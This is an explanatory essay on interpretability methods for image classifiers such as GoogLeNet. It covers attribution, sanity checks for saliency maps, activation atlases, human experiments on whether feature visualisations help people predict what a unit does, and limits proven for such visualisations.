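Suppose the Labrador logit were 2a + 3b − c, where a, b and c are the activations of detectors for floppy ears, fur and pointed ears. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = 2, the detectors contribute 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and −1 × 2 = −2, which add up to a logit of 9. The pointed ears count against the Labrador. Fur has a higher weight than floppy ears but contributes less because its detector's activation is much lower.

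The shares stop adding up to the output when the units interact. Suppose the output is a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3, so the output is 6. The rate for a is 3 and the rate for b is 2, which gives each a share of 6, or 12 in total. Each share is correct on its own, because switching off either unit would remove the whole 6, but the two units can't both be credited with all of the output.

One could instead start with both units at zero, raise them one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in the output. Raising a first changes nothing, so b gets all 6 when it is raised next. In the opposite order, a gets all 6. This is called path-dependence. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, avoids choosing an order by raising all the units together from a baseline, usually zero, and averaging the gradient. Here the average gradients are 1.5 for a and 1 for b. Multiplying each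 by the unit's increase gives 3 for both, so the shares add up to 6. It is debatable whether an equal split describes a multiplication well.

The article concedes that interactions might make attribution fundamentally flawed, and suggests that interfaces could show how path-dependent each result is. Its main defence is that the mapping between adjacent layers is "essentially linear", which makes attribution between them reliable. For layers further apart, its only support is the experience that attributing the output to high-level features gave much more consistent results than attributing it to pixels.

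The reply is sound for a single weighted sum, because the only interaction there is the switch that sets negative totals to zero. But in the Labrador example, three more named layers (mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b) lie between mixed4d and the logits, and each contains several steps. The estimate of how much a floppy ear in mixed4d raised the Labrador logit is therefore an approximation across all of these layers, and the argument about adjacent layers doesn't establish it.

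### By position or by channel

Each of the 103,488 neurons in mixed4d now has a share in the Labrador logit, but that is still far too many shares to read. The article describes two ways to add them up.

Spatial attribution adds up the shares of all 528 channels at each position, which gives a map of 196 numbers. The map resembles an ordinary saliency map, but its units are what the layer detected at each position rather than the colours of pixels. A pixel's meaning depends heavily on its neighbours and changes with the brightness of the photograph. The article computes the map for all 1,000 categories and compresses the results so one display can cover many categories. It also computes maps from one hidden layer to another, so a reader can point at a position in a later layer and see which positions in an earlier one contributed to it.

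GoogLeNet's max pooling makes these maps noisy. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the whole gradient goes back to that one value. To reduce the noise, the researchers divided the gradient among the neighbours in proportion to their activations, then cancelled the remaining checkerboard pattern. The resulting maps are easier to read but no longer show the network's exact gradient.

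Channel attribution adds up the shares over the 196 positions instead, leaving one number for each of the 528 channels, so it can identify the detector responsible. For the example photograph, it shows that the floppy-ear detector made "Labrador retriever" more likely, though the same detector can also support "beagle". Pointing at a channel's picture brings up a heat map of where the channel was active. Clicking on the picture shows which lower-layer channels contributed most to that channel and which higher-layer channels it supports most. One can also compare the strongest channels for "Labrador retriever" with those for "tiger cat".

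The map of positions shows that the puppy's head mattered but not which detector was responsible, and the list of channels shows that the floppy-ear detector mattered but not where. Even together, they don't always show which detector mattered where. Suppose that in one network the ear detector contributes 2 at the puppy's head and every other contribution is zero. In a second network, the ear detector contributes 1 at each animal's head, while the fur detector contributes 1 at the puppy's head and −1 at the kitten's. Both networks have totals of 2 for ears, 0 for fur, 2 for the puppy's head and 0 for the kitten's, but only the second used the kitten's head.

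There is also too much to look at. The article estimates that a person would need hours to go through the many channels that each affect the output slightly. Ignoring these channels is reasonable only if their combined effect is small, which the display doesn't guarantee.

### Groups made for one photograph

The channels for a dog's ear, snout and fur often become active together, so it makes sense to treat them as one item. To find such groups, the article flattens the cube of activations into a table A with 196 rows for the positions and 528 columns for the channels. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

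A ≈ S · C, with no negative entries in S or C.

Each row of C is a recipe that mixes channels in fixed proportions, and the matching column of S gives the strength of that mixture at each position. The algorithm adjusts both to minimise the squared error. Here is a small example with made-up activations:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's left ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
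| Puppy's right ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitten's muzzle | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. One has the recipe (2, 1, 0), with a strength of 2 at the left ear, 1 at the right ear and 0 at the muzzle. The other has the recipe (0, 1, 1), with a strength of 3 at the muzzle and 0 elsewhere. The fur channel belongs to both groups. Neither a list of channels nor a map of positions could show this overlap. With six groups, the full table for mixed4d shrinks from 103,488 numbers to 4,344.

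Feature visualisation then treats each recipe as a direction and makes a picture of it, and the recipe's strengths form a map over the photograph. A group's share is the sum of the shares of its parts. The reader gets a handful of items, each with a picture, a location in the photograph and an estimated effect on the label.

Excluding negative numbers suits GoogLeNet, whose activations after each layer are never negative. It also means that groups can add to one another but can't cancel out. The researchers found that this constraint made the groups less efficient at reproducing the activations, but judging by eye, the groups seemed more independent and more meaningful.

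The groups preserve different information depending on which table one factorises. A unit with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.1 contributes 0.5 to the logit, while a unit with an activation of 0.1 and a gradient of 20 contributes 2. Factorising the activations tends to keep the first unit and drop the second, although the second contributes four times as much. Factorising the contributions instead favours the units that caused the output, and factorising the gradients favours those to which the output is most sensitive. The published example uses activations, so its groups mainly summarise what the network detected.

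Each photograph also needs its own factorisation, and its groups need not correspond to those from another photograph, so this method can't show whether the network treats all Labradors alike. Groups in different layers need not correspond either. The researchers tried to make the groups of an earlier layer combine naturally into those of a later one by splitting each activation according to which later group it supports, but they were not confident that this was the best way.

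The article describes all these displays with a grammar, in which each display combines a few choices. The designer picks the content (activations or attributions), the style (feature visualisations or ordinary charts), the layer, and the grouping within that layer, such as neurons, positions, channels or factorised groups. The comparison between Labrador and tiger cat shows the channels of mixed4d as feature visualisations, filtered by their attribution to the two categories. The grammar is useful mostly for finding combinations that nobody has built. For example, the article proposes a display that would show which training photographs led the network to treat floppy ears as evidence for a Labrador.

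### Would a scrambled network give the same explanation?

Seven months after the article, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test of attribution, which replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended on anything the network learned.

They applied this to Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, randomising its weights in 17 steps from the output layer downwards. The plain gradient map changed, and so did the map from GradCAM, a method that weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. The maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. So did those from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps. These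 two methods produce some of the best-looking maps, and their output closely resembles that of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no neural network.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input fell in between. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. But the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. If a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 5, 5 and the gradients are random numbers of size 1, the products are 0, 0, ±5, ±5. The bright object shows up whatever the gradients are, and only the signs of the products depend on the network.

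In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the training labels instead of changing the weights. They trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of these labels, so accuracy on new images was no better than chance. On handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. An analyst judging the map by its appearance could have mistaken it for a legitimate explanation.

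The Distill displays multiply an activation by a gradient, so they could have the same weakness. A spatial map of mixed4d might outline the puppy only because the activations there are large. But GradCAM also combines hidden activations with gradients, and it passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. They did not test the Distill version, so it is unclear whether it would pass. The signs and the ranking of the shares are safer evidence than the outline the shares form.

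Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, but a map of a random, untrained network may highlight it too. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ, and Guided Backprop passed on these tasks. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso, whereas the untrained network's maps covered both photographs.

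This seems a fair correction to the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the network, but it doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph of one object in the middle. For that photograph, the map looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so it can't be used to reveal a fault even if it is correct. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

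Other follow-up work supports the test, with qualifications. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights, though the results depend on how the weights are randomised. The Distill researchers altered the gradient at the pooling layers, so their spatial maps would need a separate check. Some developers now run the test routinely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports low similarity between its new classifier's maps before and after randomisation.

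Theoretical results have since shown that passing such tests isn't enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear if the shares for a sum of two functions equal the sums of the shares for each function. The paper proves that, for networks and other reasonably flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

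As a simple case, suppose an output rises with *a* until the output reaches 1 and then stays there, and that *a* is 5. Integrated Gradients assigns *a* a share of 1, which is the right total, even though moving *a* to 4 or 6 wouldn't change the output. Activation times gradient assigns it a share of 0, which is right about small changes but wrong about what would happen if *a* disappeared. Neither score describes both effects, so Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know. Running the model many times on altered inputs can then work better than more complex methods.

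Correlated features cause a separate problem, which the Distill article treated as a technicality. If floppy ears and dog fur nearly always occur together, one model may rely more on the ears and another, equally accurate, more on the fur. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features. This is less of a problem for explaining one fixed network than for drawing general conclusions about how to recognise a Labrador, but the ranking may change if the network is retrained.

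The natural way to check an attribution is to switch off the floppy-ear channel and see how the Labrador logit changes. Testing every neuron in mixed4d this way would take 103,488 runs, whereas one backward pass gives all the gradients. For language models, *Attribution Patching* replaces separate tests with a linear approximation that estimates the effect of swapping any activation between two inputs. It gets every estimate from two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers can then run the real experiment on only the few units with the largest estimated effects.

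### From one photograph to a million

The methods described so far explain one photograph at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to chart what a whole layer of GoogLeNet represents. They compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, and the combinations of neurons that photographs actually activate to words. Although a list of the letters is complete, one learns more about English from the words.

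They ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network and kept the activation vector from one random position in each, avoiding the edges. In a typical layer, each vector is a list of about 500 numbers. The UMAP algorithm then placed each vector as a point on a flat map, so that similar vectors mostly ended up near each other. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell and used feature visualisation to draw the average. The size of each picture shows how many vectors fell into its cell, and its label is the category that those vectors support most on average, estimated by activation times gradient.

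The drawing step needed a different objective. If v is the average vector and h the vector that the generated image produces, the usual choice is to maximise the dot product h · v, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A high score can then come from an h that is long but points somewhat the wrong way. The atlas instead maximises

(h · v)<sup>n+1</sup> / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)<sup>n</sup>,

which is the dot product times the n-th power of the cosine of the angle between them. Take v = (1, 0). The dot product prefers h = (4, 3), with a score of 4, to h = (3.5, 0), with 3.5. With n = 1 the scores become 3.2 and 3.5, so the vector that points the right way wins.

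In mixed4c, about halfway through the network, one corner of the atlas shows animal heads. The area below them shows fur, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, and then beaches and open water. Another region shows people, although few of the categories describe people. The labels there are for things people use or wear, such as "hammer" and "bow tie". Sand and water appear separately in mixed4c, and both support the label "sandbar". In the later layer mixed5b, a single picture combines them.

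One can also restrict the atlas to the activations that support a particular category, and doing so revealed a fault in the network. In a blog post of the same title, Carter (2019) describes how the atlas for "great white shark" contains water and triangular fins, but also something that looks like a baseball. The researchers suspected that one detector was responding both to the red stitching on a baseball and to the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. If so, adding a baseball to an image should make the network more likely to label it a shark. They pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph that the network had labelled "grey whale", and the label changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the label changed to "baseball".

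This is much better evidence than the atlas alone, because the researchers made a prediction from the picture and then changed the input to test it. For each of several confusions, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs. The patches produced the intended label about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. For comparison, they also tried patches of random noise, to make sure that a patch did not work merely by covering part of the object.

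Another of these tests relied on a correlation in the training data rather than a detector with two uses. The network distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food in them. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that adding a patch of noodles to a corner of the photograph made the network misclassify it 45% of the time. The best of the other patches succeeded 93% of the time.

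However, the researchers picked these confusions by hand in a single network, and they say that many comparisons between categories yield no such patch. A systematic search would probably find more effective patches. The atlas was useful because it helped researchers decide where to look before anyone knew there was a problem, though that benefit is hard to measure.

An atlas can only show combinations that occur in the photographs it samples. Averaging can hide a rare activation that shares a cell with common ones, and the layout depends on UMAP's settings and the grid size. Carter and colleagues also tried grouping the vectors directly with clustering algorithms, which guarantees that each average lies near real activations, but they found the pictures harder to interpret and kept the grid. Because every atlas has its own layout, similar features land in different places even in two layers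 of the same network. The researchers found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models, so the method did little to show how a change in training had affected a model.

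## Do the pictures help people predict what a unit will do?

The developers of feature visualisation mostly judged their pictures by looking at them. A stricter test is whether someone else can use the pictures to predict how a unit will respond to a new photograph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, similarly defines an explanation's usefulness as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it. Nobody appears to have run such a test on units inside an image network until 2020, eleven years after Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualisation.

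### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of channels in GoogLeNet. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the stronger. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. In two conditions, participants also saw 18 reference images, nine that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were optimised pictures made with the 2017 method in one condition and ImageNet photographs in the other. A third condition had no reference images.

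With the optimised pictures, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time. Without any reference images they were close to chance, so the pictures raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points. But with photographs they were right 92% of the time, and were more confident and almost four seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them.

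A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 65% if it was an optimised picture and 73% if it was a photograph. The 65% is discouraging for displays such as the semantic dictionary, which show one picture per channel. With all 18 references, participants scored 72% with optimised pictures and 91% with photographs. The 72% is ten points lower than the score for optimised pictures in the first experiment, so that earlier 82% may be too high.

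Experts did no better than lay people. Participants also did about as well on randomly chosen channels as on ones that *Feature Visualization* had picked out as easy to interpret, which is some reassurance that the published examples are not far from typical.

The photographs had a built-in advantage in this task. The references and the test images were both photographs with extreme activations, so a participant could match them by their general look. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images, so tests should use natural images. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but the task can't show whether participants understand what causes the activation. In the earlier example, a unit detects birds, and every bird in the collection sits on a branch. A participant who wrongly believes that the unit detects branches will still pick the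 right photograph every time.

### Covering part of the photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They started with a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They positioned the square to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

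This is a harder test because both copies show the same scene, so matching by general look doesn't help. The participant has to know which part of the scene activates the unit, and predicting the effect of a change is a large part of understanding a cause. Optimised pictures should also have an advantage on this test, since an optimised picture for a bird detector should show the bird without the branch.

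The study involved 323 crowdworkers and more than 12,000 trials. Its main comparison had five conditions with 50 crowdworkers in each, and each person saw only one type of reference. Here are the results next to those of the first experiment from 2020:

| Reference images | Which photograph? (2020) | Which covered copy? (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 82% | 67% |
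| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Photographs and optimised pictures together | not tested | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | not tested | 66–67% |

The optimised pictures raised accuracy by seven points, and almost every other type of reference raised it by about as much. The margins of error are three to five points, so a small advantage for one type could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. The ten-point lead that photographs had in 2020 also disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from people matching images by their general look.

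Even the seven-point gain may overstate how much the references help. People reached 60% with no information about the channel, presumably because they guessed that an image classifier responds to objects. Zimmermann and colleagues also scored some simple rules that ignore the channel. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose covered area had the least variation. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the low scores.

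The test is fairly coarse because the square covers about a sixth of GoogLeNet's input. It can distinguish a bird from a distant branch but not a dog's eye from the fur around it. The averages also hide large differences between units. Participants did well on a channel that seems to respond to yellow and black, but did worse than chance on one channel in an early layer. Optimised pictures may therefore reveal what causes some units to activate, but someone looking at a new picture has no obvious way to tell whether it does.

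### Less extreme photographs

Both studies used test photographs from the far ends of a channel's range, where prediction should be easiest. Some of the same researchers tested photographs nearer the middle as part of *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), a larger study of nine networks. They kept the reference images the same but drew the strongly activating test photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. That photograph is still not typical, because about 12,800 photographs in a collection the size of ImageNet's training set would activate the unit more strongly.

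This small change brought accuracy with optimised pictures close to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test optimised pictures. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes did not reliably stay easy. The experiment used two versions of ResNet-50, not GoogLeNet, for which the 2017 recipe was designed, so accuracy might fall less with GoogLeNet.

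One could object that the harder task is unfair, since a unit may respond to one thing at its peak and to something else at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations for 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single hump with a smooth tail, which they take as a sign that the behaviour is similar at all activation levels. But a unit that responds strongly to cats and somewhat less to cars could produce an equally smooth tail. If the objection is right, it also counts against the pictures, because an image of a unit's peak response can't represent its ordinary behaviour.

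### Are larger or newer networks easier to read?

There was some reason to hope that larger networks and training sets would make units easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so each one might not have to respond to several things. Larger training sets also tend to make a network's decisions more like people's.

The 2023 study used the task from 2020, with extreme photographs. It compared networks ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others were ResNet-50, a wider variant of it, DenseNet-201, a vision transformer, versions of ResNet-50 and the transformer trained on 400 million captioned images, and a ResNet-50 hardened against adversarial examples. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

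With photographs as references, participants scored around 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet. The most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower. Optimised pictures helped less than photographs for every network the researchers tested with both, and they seemed to become less helpful as the networks became more accurate. The hardened ResNet-50 was a partial exception. Its optimised pictures were still less useful than photographs, but they were clearly more useful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, as one would expect if adversarial patterns help spoil such pictures. The researchers did not test optimised pictures for the transformers because they knew of no method they trusted for drawing them.

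Experiments with people are expensive. This one cost about $12,000 and covered 84 units or so in each network, whereas GoogLeNet alone has roughly 7,000. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let q<sup>+</sup> and q<sup>−</sup> be the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, E<sup>+</sup> and E<sup>−</sup> the two sets of references, and s(q, E) the average similarity of a photograph to a set. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

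p = σ( α · [ (s(q<sup>+</sup>, E<sup>+</sup>) − s(q<sup>+</sup>, E<sup>−</sup>)) − (s(q<sup>−</sup>, E<sup>+</sup>) − s(q<sup>−</sup>, E<sup>−</sup>)) ] ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how confident the answers are. Suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak photograph has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The first difference is 0.3 and the second is −0.1, which gives 0.4 in the square brackets. If α were 5, p would be σ(2), or about 88%. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

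The score's correlation with the human results was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units, close to the most one could expect given the noise in the human data. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick out the 42 most and 42 least readable untested units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found the first group much easier than the second.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, which supports its early users' impression that its neurons were unusually meaningful. It also means that much of the literature is based on the most readable network tested. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, although the averages only ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. This is some evidence against Chris Olah's forecast that better models become easier to read, at least for single units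 in image classifiers. In an exploratory test, sparse autoencoder features did not score systematically better than the units they came from.

A unit counts as "readable" here when the photographs that excite it look alike, so a unit that responds to the colour blue would score very well. In a ResNet-50, the average score was above chance before training, apparently because untrained units respond to colour. It peaked after the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy rose. The researchers guess that the network learns simple detectors first and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a low score may partly reflect that a unit does something complicated, and raising the score could make the network cruder. These results also use photographs as references, so they provide little direct evidence about optimised pictures.

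*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically measures how clear the common theme of a unit's examples is and whether the examples show several distinct themes. It checks both measures against people's judgements.

### Do better-looking pictures do better?

Newer methods might help people more, but the prediction experiments used the 2017 recipe or a version with adjusted settings. Fel and colleagues compared MACO, a newer method, with older ones using three computed scores, one of which measures how closely a picture resembles real photographs of its category. That score doesn't measure whether the picture helps anyone predict a unit's response.

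Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on 58 people with three tasks. In the first, participants saw a category's name and rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture reflected it. In the second, they rated how well a picture of an inner unit matched the image patches that most excite the unit. In the third, they described a picture in their own words without knowing the category, and a language model measured how close the description was to the correct name. VITAL scored higher than the other methods on all three tasks, and its median similarity on the free descriptions was more than 0.2 higher. VITAL also did better in a further study, a multiple-choice test modelled on earlier ones including MACO's.

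The free descriptions are the most convincing of these results, because the participants saw only the picture. They show that people can tell what a VITAL picture depicts, but the unit may not respond to that thing, and participants didn't have to predict an activation in any of the three tasks. The second task also suits VITAL, because VITAL builds its picture of a unit from the patches that excite the unit most, and participants then judge how much the picture resembles such patches. Running VITAL and MACO through the occlusion task, with photographs as the baseline, would be more informative.

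### Do optimised pictures isolate causes?

*Feature Visualization* argued that optimisation separates what drives a unit from what merely accompanies it. The experiments with people don't test this, but they count against the further claim that someone who looks at an optimised picture will learn what drives the unit. On the occlusion task, which the researchers designed to detect this benefit, optimised pictures helped people no more than photographs did. Showing both together was no better, although *Feature Visualization* had suggested that the two might complement each other.

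It isn't clear why the information gets lost. People may find the pictures hard to read. Participants who saw only optimised pictures agreed relatively little about which copy to choose, and some of those in the 2020 study called the pictures exhausting. Or the pictures may accurately show what activates a unit most strongly but reveal little about how it responds to ordinary photographs, as the 99th-percentile result suggests. Better drawing methods could help with the first problem but probably not with the second.

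The occlusion study may understate how useful the pictures are to researchers, because its crowdworkers spent only four to nine seconds on a trial. A researcher can study a unit for hours, form a guess and then alter the input to check it, as Carter and colleagues did when they pasted a baseball next to a grey whale. None of these experiments measured whether optimised pictures lead researchers to better guesses than photographs would. A label based on a picture is a guess until someone checks it on altered inputs.

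## Do the pictures show how the network treats real images?

The experiments with people don't show whether the viewers or the pictures are at fault. One way to find out without people is to feed an optimised picture back into the network and compare the activations with those that photographs produce. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did this with GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes*. They reasoned that if an optimised picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats, in the middle layers as well as at the end.

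### The similarity test

The researchers used the 2017 method to draw pictures for class units, the 1,000 units in the last layer that each stand for one ImageNet category. The training labels define what a class unit detects, so nobody has to guess. For each layer, the researchers compared three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same category, two photographs of different categories, and a photograph with an optimised picture of its category.

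They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks a layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and calculates how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The raw values are hard to interpret because photographs of the same category also differ from one another, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled them:

normalised similarity = (r<sub>picture</sub> − r<sub>different</sub>) / (r<sub>same</sub> − r<sub>different</sub>).

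Suppose that, in some layer, the average correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.10 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.12 between a cat photograph and an optimised picture of a cat. The normalised similarity is then (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that the optimised picture resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and a value of 0 would mean that it resembles a cat photograph no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

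The result was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Some rise there is unavoidable because the search maximises a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in a late layer don't show that the network arrived at them in the same way.

Similarity is low from the earliest layers into the middle ones. This is harmless in the earliest layers, because a picture can show a cat with different edges and colours from those in a photograph. But in the middle layers, one would expect a good picture of a cat to activate the same detectors for paws and fur as a photograph.

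In a made-up example, a class unit's logit is the sum of the activations of three detectors, for paws, fur and a fine texture that photographs hardly contain. A cat photograph activates them at 3, 4 and 0, for a logit of 7, while an optimised picture activates them at 0, 1 and 20, for a logit of 21. The optimisation has found a real cause of high activation, but the picture reveals almost nothing about why the photograph scored 7.

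### How far the test can be trusted

Geirhos and colleagues ran a small test because they estimated that comparing all the photographs of different categories would take about 1,800 years at the speed of their code. They picked ten categories at random, made ten pictures for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

More seriously, the comparison seems to depend on position. The researchers count 802,816 values in GoogLeNet's largest layer, one for each detector at each position. An optimised picture tends to repeat its object across the image, whereas photographs often have one object near the middle. A photograph and an optimised picture could therefore activate the same detectors in different places and get a low score. The effect would be smaller in later layers, which have coarser grids, and this might explain part of the rise in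 the last third. Averaging each channel over all its positions before comparing would show how much position matters.

A reviewer asked whether the pictures fail merely because they are unlike the photographs the network trained on. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the photograph baselines with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but networks are about 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's categories. In both collections, the network still treated two photographs of the same category much more alike than it treated an ImageNet photograph and an optimised picture, except in its last few layers. The researchers conclude that an ordinary shift in the type of image can't explain the failure.

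This only partly answers the reviewer. Two NINCO photographs of the same thing can produce similar activations even if both are far from anything in ImageNet, whereas the main test compares a photograph with a very different kind of image. Comparing photographs of cats with paintings or drawings of cats would be more informative. If those pairs also scored near 0, the test would be measuring style as much as content.

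The test also covered only class units in one network, while most of the work described so far used channels in the hidden layers. A class unit comes after every other layer, so the search has many ways to activate it. There may be fewer unusual ways to activate a channel in a middle layer, but this experiment does not show whether that makes the channel's pictures more faithful.

A good score wouldn't prove that a picture represents a unit accurately, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the test and still mislead people about the unit. Dataset examples pass automatically, since they are photographs.

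### Newer pictures

The closest follow-ups from 2025 and 2026 propose new methods or apply the old one elsewhere instead of repeating the test. But one of them, by Görgün and colleagues, shows that the problem is not limited to GoogLeNet. They used the 2017 method to make pictures from five networks, then fed the pictures back into the networks they came from. The intended category came first for between 16% and 60% of the pictures, depending on the network.

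They also compared pictures of five dog breeds with photographs of the same breeds, using activations from the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, the photographs formed five separate clusters. The pictures made with the 2017 method all fell in nearly the same spot, away from every photograph. Such maps distort distances, so the size of the gap means little, but the pictures had evidently lost what distinguishes one breed from another. Pictures made with VITAL, their own method, fell in the middle of the correct clusters.

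VITAL would probably do well on the similarity test too, but this would be weak evidence in its favour, because it already optimises for something close to what the test measures. A picture can also resemble photographs to the network without being readable to people, which is a reason for caution about such scores. Pictures from another method, DeepInversion, also landed in the correct clusters, although Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in them.

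The 2017 approach can also produce the right kind of object. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* used it to obtain faces for the brain's face region. But the paper warns that these images produce stronger predicted responses than any natural image, so they may partly reflect quirks of the prediction model.

### Two functions with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could fix the problem. They proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least can't guarantee correct predictions of its response to other images unless one already knows a good deal about the unit.

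In their setting, a unit is a function f that gives every image x a value between 0 and 1. A perfect search would reveal the images with the highest and lowest values, along with those values. The viewer then has to predict f(x) for a new image x.

If an image is a single pixel x between 0 and 1, a unit that computes x² and a unit that computes √x have identical visualisations, because both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, the first unit gives 0.25 and the second about 0.71. A viewer who has only the visualisations must make the same prediction for both units, and the best compromise, 0.48, is wrong by about 0.23 for each. The viewer also can't tell whether a unit's value at x = 0.5 is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

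Higher powers make the error larger. The functions x<sup>10</sup> and x<sup>1/10</sup> also share both extremes, but at x = 0.5 they give about 0.001 and 0.93. The worst error can approach half the range between the minimum and the maximum. Always predicting the midpoint, without looking at the images, guarantees an error no larger than that. The theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images gives a better guarantee.

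The proof constructs pairs of functions made of straight pieces, such as max(0, 2x − 1) and 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x). At x = 0.5, the first is still 0 and the second is already 1. Both use max(0, ·), as GoogLeNet's neurons do, so a tiny network can compute either one exactly.

Knowing more about the function helps less than one might expect:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Do the extremes guarantee a good estimate of f(x)? | Do they show whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
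|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex, meaning it never bends downwards | No | No |
| It can't be steeper than a known limit | Only in extreme cases | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
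| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

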